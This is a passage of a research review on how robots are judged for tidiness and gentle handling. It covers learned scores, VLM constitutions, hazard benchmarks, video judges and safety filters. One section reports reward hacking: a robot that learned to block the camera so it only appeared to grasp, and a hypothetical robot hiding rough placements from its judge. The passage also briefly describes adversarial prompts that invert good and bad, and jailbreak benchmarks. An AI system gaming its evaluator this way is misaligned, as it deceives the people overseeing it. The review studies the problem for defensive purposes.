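The system plans with *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method best known from programs that play board games. The search builds a tree of possible moves from the current picture. In each round, it follows the moves with the best results so far, giving some extra weight to those it has rarely tried, and then adds a new move to the tree. To predict how the table would look after a move, a program cuts the object out of the picture and pastes it in its new place. The value of the new picture is 70% its tidiness score and 30% the outcome of a trial run of further moves, which is 1 if the table ends up tidy and 0 otherwise. The robot then makes whichever first move the search visited most often, takes another picture and searches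 again.

The robot also needs a rule for when to stop. Kee and colleagues asked 17 people to view sequences of scenes from tables that TSMCTS had tidied and say which scenes were tidy. For each person, they noted the lowest score among the scenes that person accepted. These lowest scores averaged 0.8486, so they set the stopping threshold at 0.85.

A run succeeded if the table scored above 0.85 within ten moves, with no objects overlapping or outside the work area. TSMCTS succeeded in 88.5% of 750 simulated runs and in 17 of 20 runs (85%) on a real robot arm.

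### What the 88.5% measures

The score that guides the search is also used to judge whether it has succeeded, so the 88.5% is the share of runs in which the robot reached an arrangement that its own network rated highly. If the network wrongly gives high scores to some kind of untidy table, the search will tend to find such tables, and the success rate will rise.

The network's accuracy figures don't remove this problem. On scenes that Kee and colleagues kept out of training, 92.2% of those scoring above the threshold were fully tidied (the precision), and 71.8% of the fully tidied scenes scored above it (the recall). But a scene counted as fully tidied if it came straight from a template, so these figures measure agreement with the templates, not with people. The figures also describe randomly disturbed tables, and a search through many layouts for high scores will probably hit the network's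 mistakes more often. Learned judges in general have this weakness.

The separate human studies partly answer the objection. In one, 17 people each rated 15 scenes on a scale of 1 to 5. The scenes were drawn from a set of 100 spread evenly over the range of scores. Ratings rose clearly with the score, so the network has learned something that people recognize as tidiness. The threshold study is more relevant to the search because people judged tables that TSMCTS had arranged. But its purpose was to set the pass mark, and no new group then judged whether the tables that passed were tidy.

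It also suggests that a single pass mark is too simple. Participants' average cut-off for dining tables was 0.90, apparently because they wanted the cutlery placed for use. The simulated dining tables averaged a final score of 0.904, barely above that cut-off, so some of the 92.7% that counted as successes may not have satisfied the participants.

In the most direct test, 17 people moved objects around on a screen until they were happy with the table:

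| System that arranged the table | Distance people moved objects | Rotation | Key presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| StructFormer | 88.2 cm | 150° | 143 |
| StructDiffusion | 65.3 cm | 102° | 117 |
| TSMCTS, trained only on "tidy" or "not tidy" | 60.3 cm | 201° | 104 |
| TSMCTS | 57.2 cm | 158° | 103 |

People moved objects a shorter distance when correcting TSMCTS's arrangements than when correcting those of the two earlier systems. This is evidence in its favour because they made their corrections without reference to its score. It is harder to judge whether 57.2 cm is a good result on its own. With six objects on the table, it would be almost 10 cm each, which seems like a lot for a tidy table, though the test also included partly tidied scenes that may have raised the average. Kee and colleagues also had no baseline of tables arranged by people. If participants would have moved objects 50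 cm on a table that somebody else had tidied, most of the 57.2 cm would reflect differences in taste.

The third row of the table suggests that the graded scores contributed little. When the network was trained on yes-or-no labels instead, people had to move objects only 3 cm more and reported a slightly lower workload.

In the rating study, people's ratings also varied more as the scores rose. Kee and colleagues explain this by saying that most people can agree scattered cutlery is a mess but have different standards for an orderly table. This is a problem for a robot that searches for the highest score, because it is heading for the part of the scale where people agree least. The study collected 255 ratings for 100 scenes, so it gives only a rough idea of how much people disagree.

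### The specification inside the training data

TSMCTS uses a learned score for tidiness, but it still began with 413 definitions of "tidy". Each definition is a formula. For example, "fork left of plate, knife right of plate" joins two atomic propositions with "and". The training data treats a scene as fully tidy if a program generated it from one of these formulas. Kee and colleagues write that templates can represent every tidy arrangement a person might create. This is a bold claim, because the formulas use only ten relations, and none of them expresses equal spacing or matching sizes. Another hand-written rule handles alignment by turning objects parallel to a side of the table as the robot puts them down.

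The network adds the ability to work directly from a picture, and the accuracy figures above include objects and templates that were not in its training data. But it is, in effect, a labelling function for "tidy" that Kee and colleagues trained on examples of their own specification. An owner who keeps wine glasses in two groups by size might get a low score only because nobody made a template for that arrangement.

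The labels between 0 and 1 are also somewhat arbitrary. A random move lowers the label by 0.25 whether the fork lands 2 cm away or across the table. Each sequence has only four moves, so a table with nine objects ends up labeled 0, a complete mess, even though at least five objects are still where they belong. Xu and Hsu assume less, because their training uses only the order of the pictures.

A template for a place setting also leaves out hazards. It puts the knife to the right of the plate whether an adult or a toddler will sit there. Kee and colleagues acknowledge that their network relies on objects' appearance and often fails to account for their function.

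### Writing the score as a formula

If somebody has to define tidiness anyway, an engineer can write the score as a formula that others can read. Qian and colleagues did this with a weighted average of six parts, and then tested it in a survey with 47 valid responses. Participants compared pairs of layouts on each part separately. The last column shows how often the formula and the participants favoured the same layout, leaving out ties:

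| Part of the score | What it rewards | Share of the total | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness | Objects in a group are close together | 27% | 67% |
| Alignment | Each group forms a row or column | 18% | 88% |
| Centring | The layout as a whole is near the middle | 18% | 50% |
| Orientation | Objects face the same way as in a reference layout | 14% | 83% |
| Clearance | Each object has space around it | 14% | 63% |
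| Group organization | An object's nearest neighbours are from its own group | 9% | 86% |

For centring, the formula did no better than chance. The three parts with the lowest agreement make up 59% of the total weight, while group organization, which had the second-highest agreement, has the smallest weight. This is odd because most people in Xu and Hsu's survey put grouping first, although compactness also partly measures grouping. The survey used only ten pairs of layouts for these comparisons, so the agreement percentages are rough.

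Participants also ranked sets of six layouts by overall tidiness. The formula agreed with them on 73% of pairs, and the rank correlation was 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Qian and colleagues fixed the weights before the survey, so it was a fair test. Their main results are circular in the same way as those of TSMCTS, because the same formula selects the training layouts, chooses the final layout and grades it. But a reader can see where the formula goes wrong, and an engineer could quickly lower the weight on centring, whereas correcting the network in TSMCTS would require new training data.

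Vision-language models are now used in this work, though not always as judges. In TidyFlow, a VLM identifies the objects and plans which groups should go where, and the formula does the scoring. *VULCAN* (2025), which arranges objects in 3D scenes, used a multimodal model to evaluate its results. Thirty people also compared those results with the results of three other systems, and preferred *VULCAN*'s in 54% to 70% of comparisons, depending on the rival and the question. A human check like this matters more when the judge is a model whose criteria nobody has written down.

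Scoring schemes for robots often combine properties that a program can check and properties that a person has to judge in one number. In *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?* (2026), a robot arm rearranges three cups for up to eight points. Six points are for picking up the cups and placing them correctly, and the other two depend on whether the result is orderly and whether the handles face outward from the shelf. A program could check the handles, but a person has to judge whether the result is orderly. A robot can earn 75% of the points without satisfying either condition. *LLM-GROP* (2025) rated table settings on a five-point scale, where 1 means that objects are missing and 5 is the best arrangement. An average on that scale can't show whether a robot leaves out forks or places them badly.

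### One household's idea of tidy

People often disagree about where household objects belong. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025) had 63 people put the same objects away in a pictured kitchen and living room. For each pair of people, they divided the number of placements the two shared by the number of distinct placements the two made between them. This overlap averaged 0.27 overall, with 0.33 in the kitchen and 0.22 in the living room. With ten objects in a room, an overlap of 0.27 means that two people put only about four of them in the same place.

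A robot can't learn to arrange objects tidily by averaging people's arrangements. If half of a group puts the fork to the left of the plate and half puts it to the right, the average position is on the plate. Kapelyukh and Johns collected arrangements from 75 people and tried placing each object at its average position. Eight people who had not contributed to the average rated the results 2.7 out of 10 for tidiness.

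NeatNet takes a few scenes that one person has arranged and compresses them into a short list of numbers, which a second network uses to arrange objects for that person. Left-handed and right-handed people ended up in separate clusters, although the system was given no information about handedness. On a dining table and an office desk, NeatNet's arrangements were rated 9.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.4 for a method that learned general preferences but did not personalize. People rated its dining tables slightly above their own examples (9.1 against 8.6), probably because it evened out small errors in how they had placed things. With only eight raters, that last difference could easily be due to chance.

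Storage is harder. For *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) gathered 432 arrangements of pantries, fridges, cabinets, dressers and display shelves from 72 people. Their best method, which used GPT-4 to summarize a person's earlier arrangements, chose the same shelf or surface as that person for 59% of objects.

That figure makes the method look worse than it is, because people are not consistent. Someone may always keep the mugs together but put them on either the left or the right shelf, and a strict comparison counts a prediction of the other shelf as a mistake. When 108 raters compared the predictions of four methods, they tolerated most variations and objected mainly to things in the wrong special-purpose place, such as the vegetable drawer. Even so, for grids of identical shelves, in 27% of responses raters said that no method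 had matched the person's preferences, and some added that they couldn't tell what the preferences were. *RoboTidy* (2025), a benchmark for household tidying, allows some of this variation by listing several acceptable containers for an object in order of priority.

Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, raised the 59% to 61% on the same data. They train a small model for each household and use a language model only when the two best places for an object are nearly tied, which happened for 23% of objects. Their system can also decide not to put an object away. To test this, they used a language model to invent households with different habits. The "Cluttercore" household likes everything on display and wants only 3% of the objects the robot has to deal with left alone, while "Exclusionist" wants 72% left alone.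 Across ten such types, the system left alone about 47% of the objects it should have, compared with 22% for a language model alone.

These households are fictional, and Collin and Ayub say nobody has validated them as human preferences. But knowing when to leave things alone is a valuable ability in a robot. It might have spared the child's row of water-filled glasses, although earlier arrangements of the shelf would hardly have revealed a school project. Collin and Ayub also leave homes with several users to future work, so their method doesn't yet help the owner and partner who want the same glasses in different places.

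An owner can state a preference directly. In *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (2025), one default preference is that everything should lie flat on the table, not in stacks. A program can then score the result on features chosen to fit that preference, and people separately rate it from 0 to 10.

Personal weights become risky when they cover safety as well as taste. Fashae and colleagues describe four considerations behind people's choices: what fits the space, what is convenient, what belongs together, and common-sense norms such as keeping cleaning chemicals away from food. Common sense was the only one that did not reliably predict how satisfied people were with an arrangement. Fashae and colleagues suggest that it works as a filter, ruling out some placements before the other considerations apply.

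Their planner, however, adds up all four scores, weighting them by each person's questionnaire answers. The common-sense scores come from GPT-4. The planner matched between 40% and 90% of the placements of the four people they tested. One of them had a weight of 0.40 for convenience and 0.08 for common sense. Suppose this person uses a surface cleaner every day, and the handiest place for it is the bread shelf. If that shelf gets full marks for convenience and none for common sense, a high cupboard gets the reverse, and the other two scores are equal, the planner will put the cleaner next to the bread. A hazard check that first removed the bread shelf from the options would prevent this, whatever the person's weights.

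## Letting a model judge, from written rules and from video

Developers can give a vision-language model a rule such as "handle fragile things gently" without first choosing a limit in newtons or building hundreds of templates. Before the robot acts, they use the model to judge whether following an instruction would break a rule. During or after the action, they use it to judge from video how the action went. So far these models have been much better at judging whether a robot should do something, or has done it, than at judging how well the robot did it.

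### Checking an instruction against a constitution

In Sermanet and colleagues' system, the model receives the text of the constitution, a camera image, a sentence or two of context and the instruction, and must judge whether the instruction directly violates the constitution. It returns true or false, a reason, a "fix" that would avoid the violation, and the number of the rule involved. For a robot chef told to leave a lit stove unattended, the model returned "true", gave fire as the reason and proposed turning off the stove first.

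A program can also read the probability the model assigns to "true" as a violation score. In a live test over a video call, the score was 0% for using a knife on a banana and 92% for using it on a hand on the chopping board. In another case, the model flagged cutting the banana because it classed bananas as fragile items, which its constitution protected, a mistake similar to the one Hart's literal-minded judge made about the toy car.

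A more basic limit of this kind of check is that a model given only the instruction and a picture taken beforehand can't tell whether the wine glasses will land softly or hard. "Put the glasses on the shelf" describes both equally well. The model could reject "throw the glasses onto the shelf", but to judge gentleness in advance, it would need a plan that included speeds and forces.

### Rules from imagined accidents

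Sermanet and colleagues had models write most of their constitutions, starting from ordinary pictures of homes and offices:

1. A VLM looks at a real picture and proposes an edit that adds danger, such as a small child next to the robot or a chainsaw on the table.
2. An image generator makes the edit.
3. The VLM writes several contexts for the new picture, with desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions for each. Grasping the chainsaw may suit a demolition robot but not a butler clearing the dining table.
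4. Along with the instructions, the VLM writes rules that would prevent the undesirable ones, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being.

This produces far more rules than a prompt can usefully hold. One way to shorten the list is to check each rule in turn and keep it only if the constitution doesn't already cover it and it causes no ethical conflict. Another is to have a language model summarize the rules, which turned 765 of them into a constitution of 306 lines.

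Many of these rules are soft safety principles. The 306-line constitution requires the robot to move "slowly and predictably" near people, to pass objects "safely and respectfully" and to avoid dropping things "from a height". Another constitution calls for an "organized" workspace. None of these rules gives a speed or a height, so the model applying them has to decide what meets them.

Constitutions also need exceptions. For each rule, a language model invents a situation in which the rule would give a bad result, writes an amendment to handle it, and repeats this until it finds no more. Asimov's First Law, for instance, would stop a robot surgeon from operating because surgery injures the patient, so the amended law lets the robot minimize harm instead. The developers of SLEEC rules look for exceptions in much the same way, but they ask users, carers and lawyers.

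A model might add "unless the rack requires more force" to the rule "put the glasses down gently", to cover the rack with spring clips. The amended rule would still not define how much force is too much on an ordinary shelf.

### What the 84.3% measures

The evaluation part of the first ASIMOV benchmark has 2,273 instructions, and people labelled 1,140 items. Sermanet and colleagues scored a model by how often its verdict matched the human label for desirability. Agreement reached 84.3% with their best constitution. Five rounds of amendment raised agreement from 68.7% to 80.6% for a constitution of 32 rules.

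Both results are averages over two conditions. In the normal condition, the model applies the constitution. In the adversary condition, the prompt also includes an instruction to treat good as bad and bad as good while still strictly obeying the constitution. The table gives the scores for each condition in percent, all from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
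|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the model judges desirability directly) | 0 | 83.6 | 33.6 | 58.6 |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1 | 65.1 | 75.1 |
| Asimov's three laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5 | 54.0 | 67.7 |
| Two-line "good person" constitution, amended once | 929 | 88.8 | 61.3 | 75.1 |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1 | 58.4 | 68.7 |
| 32 generated rules, amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7 | 74.6 | 80.6 |
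| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7 | 80.9 | 84.3 |

In the normal condition, the longest constitution beat having no constitution by only 4.1 percentage points, and the two-line constitution did slightly better than the longest. The large differences were in the adversary condition. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that a short, general constitution relies on the model's own sense of what is good, so it fails when something corrupts that sense. A model can follow a specific rule such as "do not exit the fenced area" without relying on that sense.

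That explanation is plausible, but it is discouraging for soft safety principles. The fence rule is robust because it is close to a checked property. "Gently" depends on the model's judgement no matter how many other rules there are, so a longer constitution would probably protect it less.

A constitution of nearly 300,000 characters is slow to process and too long for most owners to review. A set of 32 rules derived from science fiction scored 82.3% on average with 12,545 characters, which seems a better tradeoff. Amending rules can also make them worse, as ten rounds of amendment did to Asimov's laws in both conditions.

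Sermanet and colleagues expect people to edit the constitution for each setting rather than rely on a universal one. For example, one generated rule barred the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision, which might suit some healthcare buildings but would be unworkable in a house.

### Hazards in the newer benchmarks

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, presented the successor, ASIMOV-2.0. It has three parts:

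| Part | Items | What the model has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Injury texts | 319 | Which injury is likely, how severe it would be, and whether a proposed action helps |
| Injury videos | 287 | Whether somebody is at risk, and the last moment at which a robot could step in |
| Constraint images | 164 | Which objects a robot may handle, given its physical limits and operating rules |

Of the 770 items, 606 concern injuries and 164 concern constraints on the robot. None of the published categories covers how, or how much, a robot should do something, although some individual items may involve careful handling. The closest is "material properties", with 31 of the constraint images. The images came from a wider list of constraints that includes fragility, but as a reason why a robot may or may not handle an object, and a model could get every question of that kind right without knowing how hard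 to hold a glass.

The way Jindal and colleagues cleaned their data would also cause trouble for a benchmark of gentleness. Five people labelled each text and video, and the team dropped items that they disagreed on too much. For the constraint images, the team required at least 80% agreement that a forbidden object was present. This is reasonable for hazards, where the answer key should be clear. But filtering wine glass placements this way would remove the 6 N touch that people can't agree on, and a judge could then score well without being any help with the difficult placements.

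The 2025 models were good at recognizing hazards in text: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in 92.3% of cases on average. They were weaker at judging how an action would change the risk, where the best score was 74%. When the models were given video instead of text, accuracy fell by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. In the constraint images, the models pointed to at least one forbidden object between 38.6% and 75% of the time.

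Google's robotics models have improved a good deal since then. In July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the model that directs a robot refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain. Asking for help would also make sense when the placement of a glass is borderline.

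Another benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which contains disguised unsafe requests, followed in November with the release of Gemini Robotics 2.5. Gemini 4 Argon, which supervises the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5% of the requests, compared with 82% for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* gives 98.8% and 73.5%, and a total of 1,500 prompts. The two pairs of figures may come from different subsets or scoring methods, but both show a large gain.

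Gemini Robotics 2.5 also has a method that reviews the robot's reasoning while it acts. Infobae reports that safe completion of tasks rose by 33% with obstacles nearby and by 43% with people nearby. These improvements are important, but they concern collisions and harmful requests, so a robot could achieve all of them and still put glasses down too hard.

### Successful runs with poor handling

Developers usually judge a robot's run by its final state, so a run counts as a success if, for example, the can ends up in the basket. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025) looked at how the robot got there. They collected 908 successful runs by three VLAs on four tasks, and three experts graded the quality of each run as high, medium or low. In some runs the robot hit objects, dropped things repeatedly or followed an unstable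 path, and in some it seemed to have succeeded by luck.

The experts rated 201 of the successful runs at picking up an object as high quality, 66 as medium and 117 as low. A success rate counts the low-quality runs, 30% of the total, the same as the others, so a buyer who compared robots by success rate alone could easily choose the rougher one. One of the VLAs, π<sub>0</sub>, handled objects badly in its successful runs although its confidence was generally high.

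Valle and colleagues also adapted five measures of quality and eight of uncertainty to try to predict the experts' grades. Several correlated moderately to strongly with the grades. Four of the uncertainty measures come from the probabilities that the VLA assigns to its possible actions, and the other four from the sequence of commands it sends to the robot.

The simplest command measure is the average change from one command to the next. Suppose one robot receives the positions 0, 2, 4 and 6 cm, and another 0, 2, 0 and 2 cm. Both sets of commands change by 2 cm at every step, although the first robot moves steadily and the second shakes. Another measure is therefore how much the change itself, including its direction, differs from one step to the next, which is 0 cm for the steady robot and 4 cm for the shaking one.

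A program can calculate these values without a camera or AI judge, and shaking is relevant to gentle handling. But the measures describe the robot's commands, not its contact with objects, so a robot that smoothly drives a glass into a shelf can still score well.

### Grading 1,032 videos

In *VISOR*, Saurabh, Valle and colleagues (2026) tested whether a VLM could take over the experts' work. They drew 516 successful runs from the same collection, with equal numbers of each quality grade within each task, and added 516 failures. All the videos came from a simulator. For each video, a model first decided whether the robot had succeeded and then graded the quality. The prompt for quality included the rules that had guided the experts.

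Saurabh and colleagues tried six models in a small pilot. Four open models labeled every video a success, so the main test used only GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the table, F1 combines precision, the share of runs labeled successful that really were, and recall, the share of successful runs that the model labeled successful. A perfect F1 is 1.

| Task | F1 for success, GPT-4.1 | F1 for success, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct quality grades, GPT-4.1 | Correct quality grades, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
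|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move an object near another | 0.39 | 0.64 | 19% | 21% |
| Pick up an object | 0.64 | 0.70 | 39% | 22% |
| Put an object in a container | 0.84 | 0.71 | 39% | 30% |
| Put an object on another | 0.84 | 0.76 | 48% | 28% |

Guessing among three equally common grades would be right about a third of the time, and Gemini did worse on all four tasks. The comparison is rough because mistakes about success may also have lowered the quality scores, but even the best result was below half.

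GPT-4.1 was more cautious than Gemini about rating a run successful. When it rated a robot as having put an object in a container, it was right 98% of the time, but it missed about a quarter of the real successes. Gemini more often rated failed runs as successful, including runs in which the robot almost finished the task or only made the right sort of movement. In one, the robot was told to put the Pepsi in the basket but put in a Coca-Cola can.

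The mistakes about quality matter more for the wine glasses, because most of the visible difference between gentle and rough handling is in events that the models often misjudged. The models often missed hesitation, vibration, an unstable grasp, a slight collision or a brief loss of control. They also tended to rely on the final state and overlook what happened in the middle, and they often graded too high when the robot dropped or hit something near the end.

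Both models are now old, and a current one would probably do better. Some of the disagreement may also be reasonable, since Saurabh and colleagues point out that human testers can perceive the quality of the same run differently.

Delay is a bigger obstacle than cost. Each assessment was made after the run had ended, took about seven seconds and cost about $0.03. Judging 2,000 contacts a day for one robot would cost $60 a day, but seven seconds is far too slow to stop a glass that is about to hit the shelf.

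### A strong judge of success

*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) presents a more recent judge for an easier question, whether the robot succeeded. Chen trained an open model with 27 billion parameters on 52,598 records of robot attempts. The model receives the instruction and ten frames of the attempt, plus final frames from any other cameras, and returns a probability of success.

Chen reports that on 268 new attempts by a familiar type of robot, the judge had a *balanced accuracy* of 95.2%, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures. Its *AUROC*, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.993, where guessing would give 0.5.

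On 459 attempts from laboratories and robots not in the training data, the AUROC fell to 0.890. The base model, without the special training, scored 0.900 on the same attempts. So the training seems to have given RoboJev no advantage at ranking attempts in unfamiliar settings, such as a new home with new glasses. Still, 0.890 is a useful score, and Chen has released the predictions for others to check.

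These results can't be compared directly with VISOR's, because the models and the videos differ. RoboJev also judges only whether the robot followed its instruction. Labels for that are fairly easy to collect, since anybody can see whether the can is in the basket. To label quality, people have to watch the whole run and apply a standard. Valle and colleagues had 908 quality labels, compared with Chen's 52,598 records. This is probably one reason no equally strong judge of quality exists yet.

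### What video leaves out

A better model won't fully solve the problem of judging gentleness from video, because a camera doesn't measure force. A wine glass hardly changes shape when a gripper squeezes it, so a grip of 3 N and one of 30 N can look identical until the glass breaks.

Video can show only part of an impact. Suppose a 200 g glass comes down at 0.3 metres per second and stops within 1 mm. Its energy is ½ × 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.009 joules, so the average force that stops it is 0.009/0.001 = 9 N. If the shelf is harder and the glass stops within 0.5 mm, the force is 18 N. A camera taking 30 frames a second could show the speed, because the glass moves 1 cm between frames, but not the difference between the shelves, because the glass stops in less than a hundredth of a second on either. If RoboJev's ten frames were evenly spaced over a 20-second attempt, they would be two seconds apart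 and would probably miss the landing.

More video helps with visible events. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the model judges success from raw video instead of still images so that it can catch spills, slips and misalignments during a task. The video would show a glass slipping in the gripper, but not that the gripper was holding it far too tightly.

The judge could be given readings from force and touch sensors along with the images. This should work at least for detecting hard contacts, because the sensors record them directly. Neither VISOR nor RoboJev tests this, since both judge from images. Touch readings did help *Tabero*'s robot complete tasks gently, but that doesn't show they would help a model judge whether a grip was gentle.

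But once the readings are available, a program can compare them with a limit faster and more reliably than a VLM can, so the VLM is more useful for choosing the limit. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* recommends a similar division, in which a reasoning model handles the semantic side of safety and low-level controllers made for the particular robot adjust the force.

### When the wording of the prompt changes the verdict

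The standard a model applies can depend on how the question is phrased. Sermanet and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro different questions about the same instructions. It agreed with people 83.6% of the time when asked whether an instruction was undesirable, 76.1% when asked about violations of a constitution called "You Decide", and 64.8% when asked about violations of one called "No Rules".

Small additions to the prompt can also matter. In a test with seven dangerous driving situations, the same model without a constitution judged 71.4% of the commands correctly. Asking it to reason step by step raised this to 85.7%, and a reminder that the situation was real raised it to 100%. The exact percentages mean little with so few situations, but a householder would not expect a robot's judgment of danger to depend on such a reminder.

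For soft safety principles the effect could be worse, because there is no answer key to check against. If a software update changed "Was the glass handled gently?" to "Was the glass handled too roughly?", a borderline placement that failed under the old wording might pass under the new one, and the owner would notice only that the robot had become a little rougher.

Written grading rules can specify much of what "gently" means. An engineer could replace the word with a list that people can read and dispute: the glass doesn't slide, nothing else on the shelf moves, and the gripper opens only after the base is flat. VISOR shows that such rules aren't sufficient, because its prompt already contained the experts' rules and the best model still got fewer than half the grades right. Many of its errors were failures to notice a vibration or a collision, and a clearer definition of "low quality"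 doesn't make these easier to see.

Making the model work through its rules in a fixed order may help more. Jindal and colleagues trained a model on 200 images to list every object and mark whether each one met the constraint before answering. After further training that penalized violations, it broke fewer constraints than any other model they tested, and its reasoning was half as long. But each mark was a yes-or-no decision, so the result may not carry over to judging degrees of gentleness.

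### Calibration against people

A judge that makes mistakes can still be useful if it is less confident when it is wrong, because the robot can then ask a person. In VISOR, the judges' confidence was a poor guide to their mistakes. On the task of moving one object near another, Gemini's average confidence in its quality grade was 99.96%, but the grade was right 21% of the time. Saurabh and colleagues also compared the model's uncertainty with how far each verdict was from the experts'. The rank correlations ranged from about −0.02 to 0.31, where 0 means no relation.

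*Calibration* adjusts a judge's stated confidence to match how often it is right. If people agree with only 60% of the verdicts that a model gives with 99% confidence, a program can report 60% instead. Saurabh and colleagues suggest combining this with their uncertainty measures. Calibration would make the confidence figures more accurate, but it can't separate right verdicts from wrong ones if the model was equally confident in both. Nearly every video in the example above would get a confidence of about 21%, and the robot would have to ask about all of them.

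For a vague word, the model's confidence could instead match the share of people who would use the word, as the grades based on a survey of owners do. For tidiness, the relevant people are the ones who live in the house, even when they disagree.

Checking a judge this way takes a fair number of labels. If the judge agrees with people on 90 of 100 placements, its true rate of agreement could easily be anywhere from about 84% to 96%. Few owners would grade 100 placements, but a company with 1,000 robots could collect that many grades in a day by asking one owner in ten to grade the placement of a single glass. The company would then know how well the judge matches owners in general, but very little about its accuracy in any particular home.

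### Learning to please the judge

The risks grow if developers use the judge's verdicts to train the robot. Training favours whatever behaviour earns a high score, including behaviour the judge scores highly by mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly passes only 5% of rough placements, those where the robot's hand hides the glass at the moment of contact. This judge looks excellent on ordinary videos. But if rough placements are quicker, a robot trained on its verdicts may learn to hide the glass every time, and the judge will then pass all of its rough placements.

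Something very similar has happened with human judges. In 2017, OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot to grasp objects by having people compare short clips of its behaviour. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to see.

VISOR's mistakes suggest which errors a robot could exploit. A judge that passes near-complete runs and movements that merely resemble the task would reward a robot for almost finishing, and one that relies on the final state would reward it for rushing as long as it left the shelf neat. No experiment described here trained a robot against a VLM that grades gentleness, so it is uncertain how quickly a robot would learn to exploit these errors. The tidiness scores that guided a robot's search have the same weakness,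 but training gives a robot many more chances to find the judge's errors than a search of a single table does.

Rewards that a program can check leave less room for this, but they also need care. Jindal and colleagues penalized their model whenever it pointed inside a box that people had drawn around a forbidden object. A model could avoid this penalty by pointing at nothing, just as the robot hand in Huang and colleagues' experiment avoided every impact by touching nothing. Jindal and colleagues therefore also tested the model's general ability to point at things and found no statistically significant loss.

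A developer training a robot to handle glasses can take similar precautions. The force sensor can supply part of the reward, so the robot gains nothing by hiding the glass from the camera. People can grade a sample of the runs that the judge scored highest, where its errors are most likely to be. The developer can also count how many glasses reached the shelf.

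## Turning a judgement into a limit the robot obeys while moving

If the robot opens its gripper 10 cm above the shelf, the glass lands about 0.14 seconds later. Even an instant judgement of the landing would come too late, and a warning during the fall wouldn't help because the robot can't catch the glass. The robot has to change its motion before the gripper opens, when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

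A *safety filter* is a component that checks each action a robot proposes and overrides any that would lead to a failure. Engineers have long built such filters to prevent collisions, because a distance formula defines a collision and known equations describe the motion. They have no such formula or equations for sweets spilling from an open bag.

### A filter that learns from labelled pictures

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, replaced the formula and the equations with learned models. They build their *latent safety filter* in four steps:

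1. A *world model* learns from recordings how the scene changes after each action. It compresses the camera images and the arm's position into a set of numbers *z*, its internal or "latent" state, and predicts the next *z* for any action.
2. People go through the recorded images and label the ones that show a failure, such as sweets on the table.
3. A classifier ℓ(*z*) learns from these labels to output a positive number for safe states and a negative one for failures.
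4. A learning algorithm estimates a value *V*(*z*) for every state, defined by *V*(*z*) = min{ℓ(*z*), max over actions of *V*(next *z*)}.

The "max" means that the robot takes the best possible actions from now on, and the "min" selects the worst moment along the way. If *V*(*z*) is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does.

Suppose the gripper is leaning against a wine glass that topples when it tilts more than about 16 degrees. The robot can either ease off or push on:

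| State | ℓ | If the robot eases off | If it pushes on | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 1 | Upright | Tilted 10° | 1 |
| Tilted 10° | 0.6 | Upright | Tilted 20° | 0.6 |
| Tilted 20° | 0.3 | Fallen | Fallen | −1 |
| Fallen | −1 | Fallen | Fallen | −1 |

At 20 degrees the glass hasn't fallen yet, so ℓ is still positive. But both actions lead to "fallen", so *V* = min{0.3, −1} = −1. Suppose the glass is at 10 degrees and the robot's usual controller proposes to push on, which would tilt it to 20. The latent safety filter checks *V* for that next state, gets −1 and makes the robot ease off, whereas a filter that checked only ℓ would get 0.3 and allow the push.

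In practice, Nakamura and colleagues' filter intervenes before *V* reaches zero, at 0.4 in simulation and 0.3 on the real robot, to allow for errors and delays. The algorithm discounts later failures, which guarantees that the equation has a single solution but can leave *V* positive when a failure is unavoidable but distant. For example, with a discount factor of 0.95 per step and ℓ at 0.3 until the glass falls, *V* would be positive whenever an unavoidable fall was at least 29 steps away, or about two seconds at 15 steps per second. Intervening at a positive value also helps the filter catch such failures.

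### Blocks and sweets

In one simulated test, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. The table compares 50 runs without a filter, with the latent safety filter, and with an older type that overrides actions when the estimated risk of failure passes a threshold:

| Filter | Lifted the block safely | Knocked a red block over | Did neither |
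|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk threshold of 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk threshold of 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

In one recorded sequence, *V* was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip. The classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen over, so acting only on a visible failure would have been at least 14 steps too late.

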